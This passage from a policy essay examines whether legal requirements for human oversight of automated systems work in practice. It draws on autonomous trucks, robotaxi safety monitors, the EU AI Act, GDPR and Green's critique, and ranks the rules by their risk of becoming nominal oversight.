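California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a trained operator in every autonomous truck of more than 10,000 pounds, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. The 2023 bill would have required an operator who could take control of the truck or shut it down. The state could not have allowed trucks to run without operators until officials had reported on safety and jobs, in 2029 at the earliest, and legislators had held a hearing. As in New York's crew dispute, a person who no longer prevented accidents might have stayed aboard to protect employment.

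Giving operators full controls doesn't ensure that they are watching. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not brake in time. The operator had a steering wheel and a brake but was looking at a phone. Federal investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force.

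Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one a few months earlier. The investigators also criticised the company for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. Managers rarely reviewed the recordings that could have shown operators using phones.

When Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, its safety monitors rode in the front passenger seat. They could tell the car to stop or pull over but couldn't reach the pedals. Such a monitor can help if the car is creeping towards a barrier, but stopping is a poor response on a motorway with traffic close behind. When the service began using motorways, Tesla moved the monitors on those trips to the driver's seat. Texas law did not require a monitor, so the company could decide when to remove one, and it began carrying some passengers without monitors in January 2026.

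The truck company Aurora brought a person back for a different reason. It started driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks, it put an observer in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, which cited prototype parts. Aurora said that the truck didn't need the observer to operate safely and that its software would still do all the driving. By Aurora's account, the observer was not a safeguard, so the role would be nominal oversight only if someone presented it as a safeguard.

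Under California's permit system for autonomous cars, the test driver's job is meant to be temporary. A company first tests with a driver who can take over immediately, then needs a separate permit to test without one and another to offer the vehicles to the public. In April 2025, the state's motor vehicle department proposed extending this system to heavy trucks, with 500,000 miles of testing at each stage.

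Half a million miles is enough to reveal common faults, but not to compare fatal crash rates. Large trucks in the US are involved in roughly 1.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so an average truck would have 0.0085 over that distance. Driverless trucks would have to cover about 175 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse. A better test of whether the driver can be removed would be to simulate what would have happened at each takeover if the driver had done nothing. The truck isn't ready if the drivers prevented several collisions, but their watching adds little if they prevented none over a long and varied route.

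### How the rules score

In the table, "notice" means the rule requires the person to examine the case or watch the system. "Proof" means somebody must check whether the oversight works. The British general test includes the ICO's draft criteria, and the truck bill is California's vetoed 2023 bill.

| Rule | Notice | Know | Be allowed | Be equipped | Have time | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
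| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Its two-person biometric check | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| UK general test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| UK intelligence services test | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| California privacy rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| California dismissal law | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
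| California medical claims law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| US weapons directive | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| California truck bill | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Adding up the entries would be misleading, because a person needs all five conditions at once. None of the rules sets a minimum time for review. The two that score "partly" make the organisation wait for the review before acting, but the reviewer could still rush it.

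The last column matters most over time, because workloads can grow or attention can fade while the written procedure stays the same. The medical claims law allows inspections and the ICO asks for records, but only the weapons directive requires realistic trials.

### Green's case against oversight requirements

Green goes further and argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. Of the 41 policies on government algorithms that Green surveyed, 20 restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human input. Green sees all of them as a compromise. Governments want to use algorithms that may be inaccurate, biased or too rigid for individual cases. The public objects, and policymakers respond by putting a person in charge of the final decision.

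The argument also depends on the premise that people can't reliably provide this protection. Green cites American judges who raised detention rates by overriding advice to release defendants before trial, and who were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score. The task is also awkward because an agency usually buys an algorithm that predicts better than its staff do, then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes.

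If the premise holds, the requirement removes the objection to the algorithm but not the harm. Green's best example is the case of Eric Loomis, which Wisconsin's Supreme Court decided in 2016. The court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, because the judges kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful in sentencing only if it can change some sentences, and then it needs to be accurate.

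The last premise is that responsibility shifts from the people who chose the system to the staff who operate it, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man on a false facial recognition match, their chief, who had acknowledged that the system was wrong about 96% of the time, blamed a "horrible investigation". Green therefore concludes that oversight requirements can legitimise systems that governments should improve or abandon.

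The premise about human ability is well supported but too broad, because people sometimes do improve on a machine. In the default-judgment experiment, people with AI recommendations usually did better than the AI alone. Green also cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. A law therefore shouldn't assume that human oversight will succeed or that it will fail.

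The claim about legitimacy is harder to test. The Loomis judgment supports it directly, because the court's reasoning relied on judges' discretion. But a few prominent cases can't show how often an agency would have dropped a flawed algorithm if nobody had offered human oversight as a remedy. A researcher could look for proposals that legislators rejected, then passed with the same software and an added human reviewer.

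Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show by experiment that people can oversee it, rather than simply removing the reviewers. Developers would test the arrangement on volunteers, then on the staff who would do the job, and the agency would keep monitoring it afterwards. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the plan, as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, does for surveillance technology. This process would be slow, and councillors may be poor judges of an experiment, but it puts the burden of proof on the agency before the system harms anyone.

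### What a legal duty adds

Defenders of oversight laws can argue that a duty to provide human review is useful even when the reviewer is ineffective, because people can enforce it. Article 22 allowed the loan applicant in the SCHUFA case to challenge a secret score. Cigna's patients got part of their case past a motion to dismiss because their health plans required a medical director to make the decision. Without such wording, a 1.2-second review might be bad practice but not a breach of the plan.

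A duty also gives engineers a reason to write standards. Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, has published a guideline that explains Article 14 paragraph by paragraph. European standards could go further and specify a minimum review time, a maximum workload or a test with planted errors. Legislators can't sensibly choose one figure for both a credit check and a medical scan, so the Act reasonably states the aim and leaves the numbers to specialists.

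This is a good reply to anyone who wants to repeal the duties, but a weaker one to Green, who objects to approving a system before anyone has shown that the oversight works. A right to contest applies after the harm, and many people won't use it, as Cigna expected of its patients. The standards that would make Article 14 testable are also late, and they may not require testing the people involved.

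A right to contest also does not require a reviewer for every decision. British law grants that right specifically for decisions made without meaningful review. An agency could let software decide, explain each refusal, and assign its trained staff to the cases people challenge, as long as it audited a random sample of the rest. That might correct more errors than having the same staff glance at every decision.

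### Ranking the rules by risk of drift

*Drift* means that an oversight role becomes nominal, or is nominal from the start, while the organisation still appears to comply. This section ranks the rules from highest to lowest risk of drift, based on whether a token person lets the organisation avoid other duties, how precisely the rule describes the job, and whether anyone checks the result. The ranking doesn't measure how dangerous the system is.

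| Rank | Rule | Main reason for its place | What would lower the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | UK intelligence services test | An unused opportunity to intervene is enough | The general "meaningful" test, with records open to an inspector |
| 2 | GDPR, Article 22 | "Solely" invites a token reviewer, though SCHUFA limits this | A definition of involvement in the law itself |
| 3 | California dismissal law | The reviewer may check a score against its own data | A duty to consult evidence that the software didn't use |
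| 4 | UK general test | Good draft criteria, but signs that employers already fall short | Final criteria with tests of reviewers |
| 5 | California truck bill | Full controls, but long hours of watching | Attention checks, and removal based on simulated takeovers |
| 6 | California privacy rules | A precise definition, but meeting it brings an exemption | A minimum time and published reversal rates |
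| 7 | EU AI Act, Article 14 | A duty with no exemption for adding a person, but no time or test | Standards that require planted errors |
| 8 | California medical claims law | It specifies who decides and what they must consider | Logs of how long each file was open |
| 9 | US weapons directive | Realistic trials, and no need for a token operator | Senior review for supervised defensive weapons too |
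| 10 | California's staged vehicle permits | The test driver leaves once the company qualifies | A count of collisions that drivers prevented |

The weapons directive ranks low on this risk because an armed force can comply without putting a token person in front of a screen. Some readers will find that more alarming than a nominal operator, and the word "appropriate" leaves much to the department's judgement. But the directive doesn't encourage the belief that a person approved each target.

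The order of the British and Californian privacy rules is the least certain part of this ranking. California ranks lower mainly because its definition is already in force and companies will have to disclose a human role that doesn't meet it. But companies don't have to comply with the requirements for automated decisions until January 2027, whereas the ICO has already examined what British employers do. If California's agency ran a similar inquiry in 2028, it might find the same practices.

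A direct test would settle the matter better than either definition. A regulator could send 50 applications with obvious errors through a company's normal process and count how many the reviewers correct. The company's claim of human involvement would be credible if they corrected 40, however its procedures are worded. If they corrected only two, the regulator should treat the decisions as automated and restore the applicants' right to contest them.
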